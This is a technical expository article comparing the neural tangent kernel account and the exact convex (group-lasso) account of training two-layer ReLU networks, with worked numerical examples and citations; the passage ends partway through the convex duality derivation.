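# Neural tangent kernels and exact convex programs: two accounts of training a neural network

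## Two-layer networks, kernels and norm penalties

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs match labelled examples. This is a non-convex optimisation problem that can have many local minima, so a method that only moves downhill is not guaranteed to reach the lowest one. Neural tangent kernels and exact convex programs both replace this problem with a convex one, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. The kernel theory, which dates from 2018, takes the network's width to infinity, while the convex theory, from 2020, keeps it finite. Both build on older statistics and are easiest to follow for a network with a single hidden layer.

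### The network and its training objective

Take n training examples. Each has an input xᵢ, which is a list of d numbers, and a label yᵢ, which is one number. The inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the labels form a vector y. The two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons is

f(x) = Σⱼ max(x·uⱼ, 0) aⱼ,  j = 1, …, m.

Neuron j has input weights uⱼ and computes the weighted sum x·uⱼ. It outputs this sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise; this function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight aⱼ and adds the results over all m neurons, where m is the network's width. A constant offset needs no separate symbol because appending a 1 to every input has the same effect, as Zeger and Pilanci (2026) point out in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*. The network has m(d + 1) weights in total.

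Training minimises

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²).

The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squares of all the weights, with a strength β > 0 that the user picks. The usual way to minimise such an objective is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill. As the step size shrinks to zero, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth path called gradient flow.

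A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two points on it. The squared error is convex as a function of the network's outputs but not as a function of its weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) build on this contrast in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) attribute the non-convexity to the product of the two layers and to the ReLU switching on and off. Both effects appear with just one neuron and one example (x = 1, y = 1).

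When u is positive, the output is ua, so the weights (u, a) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit the label of 1 perfectly. Their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives an output of 1.5625, and the error is well above zero.

With a fixed at 1, the squared-error term is still not convex in u. It is zero at u = 1 and ½ at u = −1, where the neuron is off. At the midpoint, u = 0, it is also ½, which is above the average of the two ends, so the ReLU alone breaks convexity. The error is also flat for negative u, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction toward the solution at u = 1. Weight decay is convex, but adding a small amount does not remove either violation. The first pair of points still violates convexity for β below about 0.28, and the second for β below 0.5.

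### Many networks fit the same data

A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. Interpolation imposes n equations on m(d + 1) weights, and modern networks usually have far more weights than equations. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that the weights reaching the global minimum then usually form a continuous surface, whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. With d = 10, m = 100 and 200 examples, the surface has 900 dimensions.

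Doubling uⱼ and halving aⱼ leaves the function unchanged everywhere. Each neuron allows one such rescaling, so 100 of those 900 dimensions have no effect on the function. Most of the rest change it away from the training data. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, built a sampler that moves across the loss surface and stops only at minima, and ran it on a network fitted to seven training points. The sampled functions all pass through those points but differ elsewhere.

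We can infer very little from a low training error about how the network will behave on new inputs. Some interpolants predict well and others do not, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning*, and something other than the data has to determine which one training finds. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe three outcomes when a function passes through every noisy label. The overfitting is "benign" if the function is still right almost everywhere, "catastrophic" if it is wrong everywhere away from the training points, and "tempered" if it falls in between.

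### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest version of the problem has one example and a linear model with two weights. Let the input be (2, 1) and the label 2. Interpolation then requires

2a + b = 2,

which has a whole line of solutions. One natural rule is to take the smallest, but that depends on how one measures size.

The l2 norm is the ordinary length, √(a² + b²), and its minimum on the line is at a = 0.8, b = 0.4. The l1 norm is the sum of absolute values, |a| + |b|, and its minimum on the line is at a = 1, b = 0, where it equals 1, compared with 1.2 at the l2 solution.

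The l1 norm concentrates weight while the l2 norm spreads it, because the two penalties grow differently as weight is added. A unit of a contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of b. Under the l1 norm, every unit adds the same amount to the penalty, so the smallest penalty for a given output comes from using only a. Under the squared l2 norm, each further unit of a adds more to the penalty than the last, and the same is true of b, so the penalty is smallest when a and b are used in the ratio 2 to 1.

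*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) contrasts the l2 ball, which has no preferred direction, with the l1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions. A circle expanding around the origin first touches the line 2a + b = 2 at (0.8, 0.4), whereas an expanding diamond first touches it at the corner (1, 0), where one coordinate is exactly zero.

Both solutions fit the training example, but at the new input (1, 3) the l2 solution outputs 2 and the l1 solution outputs 1.

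Gradient descent can find the minimum-norm solution without a norm penalty. When it minimizes the plain squared error starting from a = b = 0, the gradient is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so the weights move only along that direction and stop where it meets the line, at (0.8, 0.4). The same argument works for any number of examples. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, and the only interpolant built from such combinations is the one with the least l2 norm. From a different starting point, gradient descent ends at the interpolant nearest to that point.

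This conclusion depends on how the weights enter the model. If a = p² and b = q², and gradient flow on p and q starts from the same small positive value α for both, then b = α√a along the whole path. With α = 0.01, training ends near a = 0.995, b = 0.01, which is almost the l1 solution. Bartlett and colleagues review the general result, which holds whenever the limit as α goes to zero exists and fits the data. Squaring the parameters changes the norm even though the examples and the loss are the same as before.

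### Kernels and the minimum-norm interpolant

A linear model in d inputs is rather limited. Kernel methods keep the linear algebra but replace the input x with a longer, possibly infinite, feature vector φ(x). The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). It works as a similarity score, which is how *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) introduces it. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

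Every kernel defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm on that space. For a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the squared RKHS norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). It equals the smallest squared l2 norm of any weight vector w with f(x) = w·φ(x), so it extends the l2 norm of the previous example to functions. The choice of kernel determines which functions have a small norm and so count as simple. For kernels like the Gaussian, the norm is small for smooth functions and large for wiggly ones.

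Kernel ridge regression minimises squared error plus a penalty on this norm,

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) ‖f‖²,

over all functions in the space. That looks like an infinite-dimensional search, but it collapses. Split any candidate f into a part built from the n functions k(·, xᵢ) and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it does nothing for the fit and only adds to the norm. The best f therefore has no such part, and what remains is a problem in n coefficients with the solution

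f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input. (Many papers average the error over examples, which turns λ into nλ.)

As λ shrinks to zero the fit to the labels becomes exact. If K is invertible, the limit is

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

the minimum-norm interpolant: of all functions in the RKHS that pass through the data, the one of smallest norm. The toy problem is a special case. With the plain linear kernel x·x′ and the single input (2, 1), K is the number 5 and the formula gives (2x₁ + x₂)·2/5, or 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. At λ = 1 the ridge solution is a = 2/3, b = 1/3, the same direction but shorter.

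Practitioners used to consider λ = 0 a mistake, because an exact fit also fits the noise. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with nine values of λ from 0 to 1.28. For almost every pair, λ = 0 gave the lowest test error. They attribute the result to high-dimensional inputs, the curvature of the kernel and favourable structure in the data, and their theorem assumes that d grows in proportion to n. Bartlett and colleagues also discuss a kernel with fixed input dimension for which fitting noisy labels exactly always harms prediction, so the result does not justify interpolation in general.

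The labels y enter the formula only once, as a vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The user's choice of kernel k determines which inputs count as similar and which features incur a small norm penalty, regardless of the labels.

### The lasso and the group lasso

Putting the l1 norm in place of the l2 penalty gives the lasso, which *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) credits to Robert Tibshirani's work of 1996. For a feature matrix A and coefficients z it minimises

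½ ‖Az − y‖² + β ‖z‖₁.

On the toy example, the lasso solution is exactly b = 0 and a = 1 − β/4 for any β between 0 and 4, and both weights are zero for larger β. A ridge penalty shrinks a and b together and never makes either one exactly zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) draws the same contrast in general, noting that l2 constraints rarely produce exact zeros. Because the lasso does produce them, statisticians use it to select variables as well as to fit their coefficients.

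Sometimes the variables come in natural blocks that should stay or go together. The group lasso handles this by penalising the sum of the l2 lengths of the blocks, known as the group norm:

½ ‖Az − y‖² + β Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂,

where z_g is the block of coefficients in group g. When every block holds a single number, this is the ordinary lasso. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) illustrates the difference in the solutions. The lasso leaves non-zero entries scattered anywhere, and the group lasso keeps or drops whole groups.

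A slightly larger equation shows how the two norms combine. Take

2a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ = 2

with the blocks (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and compare the interpolants that minimise each norm.

| Norm minimised | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| l1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group norm | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The group norm acts like l1 between blocks, so it sets the entire b block to zero. Within the remaining block it acts like l2 and spreads the weight exactly as in the two-variable problem.

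### A training path and an optimum

In the kernel account, training a very wide, randomly initialised network by gradient flow amounts to regression with one fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. In the convex account, minimising the weight-decay objective of a two-layer ReLU network with enough neurons is equivalent to solving a group-lasso problem. Each group of variables in that problem corresponds to one possible set of training examples on which a neuron is active.

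*Fixing the NTK* (Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) connects the two accounts algebraically, but they describe different things. The kernel account describes how the network's function changes during gradient flow from a particular starting point, and Jacot and colleagues need no weight decay to derive it. The convex account describes the best solution of a regularised objective, whichever algorithm is used to look for it. If gradient descent on a finite network gets stuck in a poor local minimum, Pilanci and Ergen's theorem still holds, because it describes the optimum that gradient descent failed to reach.

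## The kernel view: very wide networks train as regression with a fixed kernel

Supporters of the kernel view study how a network's outputs change during training, rather than how its weights change, because the squared error is convex in the outputs. They show that if the network is wide enough and starts from suitably scaled random weights, its outputs under gradient flow follow the same path as in regression with a fixed kernel, which one can write down before training. Jacot and colleagues derived this kernel for fully connected networks of any depth and called it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the labels.

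### From moving weights to a moving function

Collect all the weights in one vector w, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to w. Gradient flow on the squared error moves the weights at the rate

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not it is a training input, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

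df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

or, with the training inputs stacked in X,

df(x)/dt = −K_t(x, X)(f(X) − y).

K_t is the NTK at time t, a kernel whose feature vectors are the gradients. Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to the example's current error and its similarity to x under K_t.

This equation is exact at any width, but it is not much use yet because K_t depends on the weights. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the derivation takes three lines, but the resulting kernel is random at the start and changes throughout training. For example, take a single neuron with x = 1 and y = 1. While the neuron is on, its output is ua, its gradient is (a, u), and the kernel is a² + u². If both weights start at 0.1, gradient flow keeps them equal and converges to u = a = 1, so the kernel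 grows from 0.02 to 2, a factor of 100.

### The kernel at the random start

The theory puts a factor of 1/√m in front of the network,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(x·uⱼ, 0),

and draws every weight independently from the standard normal distribution. One can absorb the factor into the output weights. The training path then stays the same as long as the output weights learn m times more slowly.

The gradient with respect to the input weights uⱼ is aⱼx/√m if neuron j is on at x, and zero otherwise. The gradient with respect to aⱼ is max(x·uⱼ, 0)/√m. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and adding over neurons gives

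K₀(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ [aⱼ² (x·x′) 1{neuron j on at x and x′} + max(x·uⱼ, 0) max(x′·uⱼ, 0)],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This is an average of m independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows, with random deviations of order 1/√m.

To find the fixed value, let θ be the angle between x and x′. Whether a neuron is on at each input depends only on the direction of uⱼ within the plane that contains both inputs, and this direction is uniform around the circle. The directions that switch the neuron on at both inputs form an arc of angle π − θ, so the probability is (π − θ)/(2π). The average of aⱼ² is 1. A similar integral gives the average of the other product, and the limiting kernel is

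K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − θ)/(2π) + |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

Training the input weights yields the part with x·x′, and training the output weights yields the part with |x||x′|. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) has only the input-weight part, for inputs of length 1, because the output weights of its networks stay fixed. Bietti and Mairal give the full kernel in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), but theirs is twice as large as the one here because they scale the output by √(2/m).

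For inputs of length 1 the values are as follows.

| Angle between inputs | From input weights | From output weights | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 30° | 0.361 | 0.440 | 0.801 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error at x therefore strongly affects the output at nearby inputs, weakly affects it at inputs at right angles to x, and has no effect at −x, where every neuron that is on at x is off.

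### Why the kernel stays fixed during training

The factor 1/√m also determines how far the weights move. Suppose every neuron moves a distance δ in a direction that helps fit the data. Each neuron changes the output by about δ/√m, so all m together change it by about √m·δ. A δ of only about 1/√m is therefore enough to change the output by 1.

| | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of one neuron | 0.1 | 0.01 |
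| Its effect on the output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Effect of all neurons together | 1 | 1 |
| Share of neurons that could switch at a given example | 8% | 0.8% |

These are orders of magnitude, since the constants depend on the data. The last row assumes an input x of length 1. A neuron can switch on or off at x only if x·uⱼ starts closer to zero than the distance the neuron moves. Because x·uⱼ starts with a standard normal distribution, few neurons can switch when that distance is small. The others stay on or off, and their weights, which are of order 1, barely change. The kernel is an average over all the neurons, so it barely changes either.

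Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this into a proof for two-layer ReLU networks. They train the input weights only, with the output weights fixed at random signs. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The proof runs in a loop:

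1. While the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel matrix stays above λ₀/2, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).
2. A neuron moves no faster than √(n/m) times the length of the error vector. If the error shrinks exponentially, the neuron's total journey is at most 2√n |f₀(X) − y| / (λ₀√m), where f₀ is the network's function at the start.
3. If m is large enough, this distance is too short for many neurons to switch, so the eigenvalue never falls to λ₀/2.

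Gradient flow therefore reaches zero training error with high probability over the random initialization. The width the theorem requires grows as n⁶/λ₀⁴, so doubling the number of examples multiplies it by 64 even if λ₀ does not shrink. Du and colleagues used the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant at any depth, but their proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite training time and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2023 result by Lai and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks in which training updates all the weights. With a suitable initialization and enough width, the network's output stays within any chosen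 distance of the kernel prediction, at every input and at every time during training.

Actual networks show the same trend. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as one over the square root of the width. The kernel changed even less, and its change fell at a rate closer to one over the width. Jacot and colleagues compared networks of width 500 and 10,000 after 200 steps. The narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's had hardly changed.

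### Lazy training is a matter of scale

If the gradients stay fixed, the network is linear in its weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ holds the starting weights. It is still a non-linear function of x. Training that stays close to this linearisation is called lazy training, or the kernel regime.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) attributes laziness to the scale of a model's output rather than its width. If the output is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights have to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output, and the gradients change little over such a short distance. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy for large α, provided its initial output stays bounded.

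Even a network with four weights can train with a nearly fixed kernel if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α. Suppose two neurons have opposite signs, so that the output at x = 1 is α(u₁a₁ − u₂a₂), and all four weights start at 1. The initial output is then zero. With a label of 1 and α = 1, gradient flow moves the weights by up to 27% and raises the kernel by 12%. With α = 100, the weights move by about 0.25% and the kernel by about 0.001%.

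Whether a wide network becomes lazy depends on how its output is scaled. Chizat and colleagues show that a two-layer network with m neurons, whose output is multiplied by α(m), becomes lazy if m·α(m) grows without limit. With α(m) = 1/√m, this product is √m, so the network becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the product stays at 1, and each neuron has to move a distance of order 1 however large m is. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call the 1/m case the mean-field scaling and note that it also needs a rescaled learning rate.

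Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every starting weight quadruples the output. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) credits Chizat and colleagues with shifting attention from width to the scale of the starting weights.

Halverson objects that a network with a fixed kernel does no feature learning, meaning that its hidden layer does not adapt to the labels, and concludes that this regime cannot be central to deep learning. Chizat and colleagues also doubt the regime's practical value, since their image classifiers lost accuracy when they made training lazy. Jacot and colleagues emphasize that the hidden layers do learn collectively, even though each neuron's change vanishes. The table of kernel values supports this, since half of the kernel at zero angle comes from the input weights.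 These positions are compatible because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output while leaving the hidden layer's measure of similarity between inputs almost unchanged.

### The function that training reaches

Once the kernel is constant, the equation for the outputs is linear. With K again standing for the kernel matrix of the training inputs, the errors on the training set obey

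f_t(X) − y = e^(−Kt) (f₀(X) − y),

where e^(−Kt) is the matrix exponential. Putting this back into the equation for a general input and integrating over time gives

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀(X)).

Lee and colleagues point out that one can evaluate this formula at any time t without running gradient descent. If K is invertible, the exponential vanishes as t grows and leaves

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

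This function fits every label, but it is the minimum-norm interpolant K(x, X)K⁻¹y only if f₀ is zero. In general, training adds to f₀ the function with the smallest RKHS norm that corrects its errors. Chizat and colleagues call this a "kernel method with an offset". In linear regression, gradient descent likewise ends at the interpolant nearest to its starting point.

The offset does not shrink as the network gets wider, because for an input of length 1, f₀(x) has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71, at every width. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and we want a prediction for a new input at right angles to it. The kernel between the two inputs is 0.159, so the minimum-norm interpolant predicts 0.16. If the network starts at 0.5 on the training input and −0.6 on the new one, its prediction after training is −0.6 + 0.159 × (1 − 0.5), or about −0.52. Over all random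 starts of an infinitely wide network, the prediction is normally distributed with mean 0.16 and standard deviation 0.68, so the random start affects it far more than the training example does.

One way to remove the offset is to subtract f₀ from the network's output throughout training, which doesn't change the gradients. Another is to create the neurons in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, as Chizat and colleagues do in some of their experiments. The outputs of each pair cancel at the start but their gradients do not, so the limiting kernel is the same. Averaging the predictions of many independently initialized networks also works, as Halverson notes, because f₀ averages to zero.

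Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted spread on four training points on a circle, using ten random starts each at widths 50 and 1,000. At both widths, the mean and variance of the trained functions were close to those given by the infinite-width formula.

### Early stopping and the kernel's eigenvalues

Each of the n eigenvectors of the matrix K is a pattern of values across the training set. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), independently of the others. Gradient flow therefore fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

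With two training inputs of length 1 at an angle of 30°, the kernel matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.801 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.801 for the pattern (1, 1), in which both outputs rise together, and 0.199 for the pattern (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls. If the labels are 1.2 and 0.8 and both outputs start at zero, then at t = 2 the network has learned 97% of the average label but only 33% of the difference, and its outputs are 1.04 and 0.91. Stopping here is better than fitting the difference if it is noise, but loses information if it is real.

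Jacot and colleagues use this to justify early stopping, since patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier. For 512 handwritten digits, with the error averaged over the examples, they found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant pattern. The error along that pattern halves in about 15 units of time, while the error along the second takes about 640 to halve.

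They also trained networks to learn only the second pattern. In the infinite-width limit, the function should move in a straight line to its target, and wider networks strayed less from that line. Narrower networks reached the target sooner, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to the growth of their kernels during training.

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. When the initial output is zero, stopping at time t keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of the labels' component along each eigenvector, whereas ridge regression with penalty λ keeps λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ). Both fractions are near 1 for large eigenvalues and near 0 for small ones. Li and colleagues report that when t is set to about 1/λ, the two methods improve at the same rate with more data, except on very smooth target functions, where ridge regression improves more slowly.

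### A known space of functions

In the kernel limit, training favours functions with a small RKHS norm, whereas for a finite network it is hard to say which functions training favours. Bietti and Mairal worked out what this norm measures for inputs on the unit sphere. Any reasonable function on the sphere is a sum of components of degree k = 0, 1, 2, …, called spherical harmonics, which oscillate faster as k increases. The kernel's eigenvalue for degree k falls as k^(−d), where d is the input dimension. The squared norm divides the square of each component by its eigenvalue and sums the results, so a component of degree k adds about k^d times its square.

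With d = 3, doubling the degree k multiplies the squared kernel norm by 8. If only the output weights train, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2) and the factor is 32. Fast-varying functions therefore have large norms in both cases, but the norms are smaller when the input weights also train. An even function (f(−x) = f(x)) has a finite norm if it has at least d/2 bounded derivatives. If only the output weights train, the corresponding condition is at least d/2 + 1 bounded derivatives.

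The larger space includes less smooth functions. When only the output weights train, a function's norm limits how steep it can be. Bietti and Mairal show that when both layers train, functions of norm 1 can be arbitrarily steep, although they still change by no more than a multiple of √r over a short distance r on the sphere. They suggest that the full kernel may do better when data are plentiful, and that smoother kernels may do better when data are scarce.

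Without a constant offset in the inputs, the eigenvalue is zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards, so the space is missing those degrees. This is because ReLU is half a linear function, which has degree 1, plus half an absolute value, which is even. Appending a 1 to every input can restore the missing degrees. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that the two-layer kernel with an offset is equivalent to the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ), which, unlike the Gaussian kernel, does not square the distance.

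Strictly, these results apply only in the infinite-width limit. Bietti and Mairal point out that a finite-width network is not in this function space and may be less stable than functions that are, especially away from the training data.

### Deeper networks

The derivation from gradient flow never used the number of layers. To get the kernel for a deeper network, Jacot and colleagues build it up one layer at a time:

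new kernel = old kernel × average product of activation slopes + average product of activations.

The averages are over the random weights, for the two inputs being compared. The added term comes from training the new output layer, and the multiplied term comes from all the layers below. For ReLU, each average has a closed form like those in the two-layer kernel. Bietti and Mairal give a similar construction for convolutional networks, which process images in small patches.

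Depth changes how similar two inputs are under the kernel. The kernel value for inputs at right angles is 0.16 times its value at zero angle with one hidden layer, and 0.23 times with two. On the sphere, however, depth adds no functions to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), as the title of *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) implies. It only changes each function's norm.

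The kernel can also become uninformative as depth grows. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that as the number of layers grows, the suitably scaled kernel stops distinguishing near inputs from far ones. For ReLU and inputs of equal length, it ends up assigning the same similarity to every pair of different inputs. They trained both ordinary and linearised networks on handwritten digits, and both learned with 3 layers. With 300 layers and a carefully chosen initialization, the ordinary network still learned, but the linearised one scored about 10%, no better than guessing. The formula therefore covers any fixed depth, but the width has to be large for that depth, and the kernel may be useless when the network is very deep.

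### The conditions, and the trouble with weight decay

The kernel description requires a large width m, an output scale such as 1/√m, independent random starting weights and small enough steps. Lee and colleagues prove that below a certain learning rate, gradient descent stays within order 1/√m of the linearised path. Guaranteeing zero training error also requires an invertible kernel matrix. The path has a closed form only for squared error, although the linearisation also holds for other losses.

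These conditions leave out standard weight decay because it undermines the argument that the kernel stays fixed. Weight decay adds −βw to the velocity of the weights, which pulls them towards zero just as strongly in a wide network as in a narrow one. If this pull acted alone, every weight would shrink as e^(−βt). With β = 0.01, the weights would lose 63% of their size by t = 100, and the kernel, which is quadratic in the weights, would fall to 14% of its starting value. By comparison, fitting the data moves a neuron by only about 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons.

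The loss gradient opposes some of this shrinkage, but the proof by Du and colleagues still fails. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network quadruples its output, and it follows that the outputs now obey

df(x)/dt = −K_t(x, X)(f(X) − y) − 2βf(x).

When the outputs stop changing, the two terms balance, so the training error is not zero unless the labels are all zero. The error no longer shrinks exponentially to zero, and the proof no longer bounds how far the weights travel. For times much shorter than 1/β, the pull has little effect, and the kernel can still be a good approximation.

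A different penalty avoids the problem. If one penalises the distance from the starting weights, (β/2)‖w − w₀‖², the linearised network reaches

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)(K + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

which is kernel ridge regression with the same offset as before. This penalty holds the weights near their random start, where the linearisation is accurate. Standard weight decay pulls them away from it, towards zero.

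## The convex view: weight-decay training is a group-lasso problem

The kernel description needs very wide networks, and standard weight decay undermines it. The convex view applies to networks of finite width and includes weight decay in the problem. Its central result is the group-lasso equivalence that Pilanci and Ergen proved for two-layer ReLU networks. In an extended version, *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) stress that this is useful in practice because a convex problem has no bad local minima, so the quality of the result no longer depends on the random start or the step size.

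### Networks that contain every possible neuron

In 2005, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues introduced the idea of making training convex by enlarging the network. In *Convex Neural Networks*, they imagined a hidden layer that already contains every possible neuron, so only the output weights need training. The network's output is linear in those weights, so the objective is convex if the loss and penalty are convex. With an l1 penalty, most output weights become exactly zero, and the remaining neurons form an ordinary finite network. For the hinge loss, a common choice in classification, Bengio and colleagues proved that n + 1 neurons are enough.

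The possible neurons form a continuum, so one cannot simply list their output weights and add them up. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, replaced the list with a measure μ, which spreads positive and negative output weight over all possible input weights u. They proved that the penalty still produces sparse solutions. For a ReLU network with squared error, the problem is to minimise

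½ ‖∫ max(Xu, 0) dμ(u) − y‖² + β ‖μ‖_TV

over all measures on vectors u of length at most 1. Here max(Xu, 0) is the list of the neuron's outputs on the n training examples. The total variation ‖μ‖_TV is the total amount of output weight regardless of sign, and for a network with m neurons it is just Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, analysed this problem in depth and noted that it has a solution with at most n neurons. The kernel interpolant is also a sum of n functions, but those functions are known before training, whereas most of the effort in solving this problem goes into finding the neurons.

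The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues adds one neuron at a time. It looks for the neuron whose outputs correlate most strongly with the current errors, adds it, and refits all the output weights. It stops when no possible neuron has a correlation above the penalty strength, at which point the network is globally optimal. For neurons that output only +1 or −1, the search amounts to finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error. This takes about n³ steps for two-dimensional inputs but is NP-hard when the dimension can grow. For ReLU neurons, one has to maximise

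Σᵢ rᵢ max(xᵢ·u, 0)

over all u of length 1, where rᵢ is the current error on example i. This function can have many local maxima. Bach tried several convex relaxations, found none strong enough for a provably polynomial-time algorithm, and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

This earlier work produced finite networks as solutions, so Pilanci and Ergen are a little harsh in describing it as restricted to infinite width. The obstacle was the search for the next neuron, which their theorem changes.

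### Weight decay acts as an l1 penalty

The derivation starts from the fact that multiplying uⱼ by a positive number γ and dividing aⱼ by it leaves the network's function unchanged. The weight-decay penalty does change, and it is smallest when the two layers have equal size. For any γ,

½ (γ²‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²/γ²) ≥ ‖uⱼ‖ |aⱼ|,

with equality when γ² = |aⱼ|/‖uⱼ‖. For example, the weights (2, ½) and (1, 1) give the same function in a network with one neuron and one input. Half the sum of squares is 2.125 for the unbalanced pair and 1 for the balanced one, and the product is 1 for both.

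At a minimum every neuron must be balanced, since otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty at no cost to the fit. We can therefore replace (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²) with

β Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖ |aⱼ|

without changing the minimum. If we then move the length of each uⱼ into its output weight, so that every uⱼ has length 1, the penalty becomes β Σⱼ |aⱼ|. This is the l1 penalty of the older work, but it now comes from ordinary weight decay. The sum of squares in the weights behaves like an l1 norm on the neurons because each neuron's contribution is a product of two weights.

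### One constraint for every possible neuron

The next step is to find a lower bound on the objective that holds for networks of every width. Let r be any list of n numbers that satisfies

|r·max(Xu, 0)| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1.

Write e = y − f(X) for the network's errors on the training set. Because ‖e − r‖² cannot be negative, ½‖e‖² is at least r·e − ½‖r‖². Substituting the definition of e shows that the objective is at least

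r·y − ½‖r‖² + Σⱼ (β|aⱼ| − aⱼ r·max(Xuⱼ, 0)).

The condition on r makes every term of the sum zero or positive, so the objective is at least r·y − ½‖r‖².

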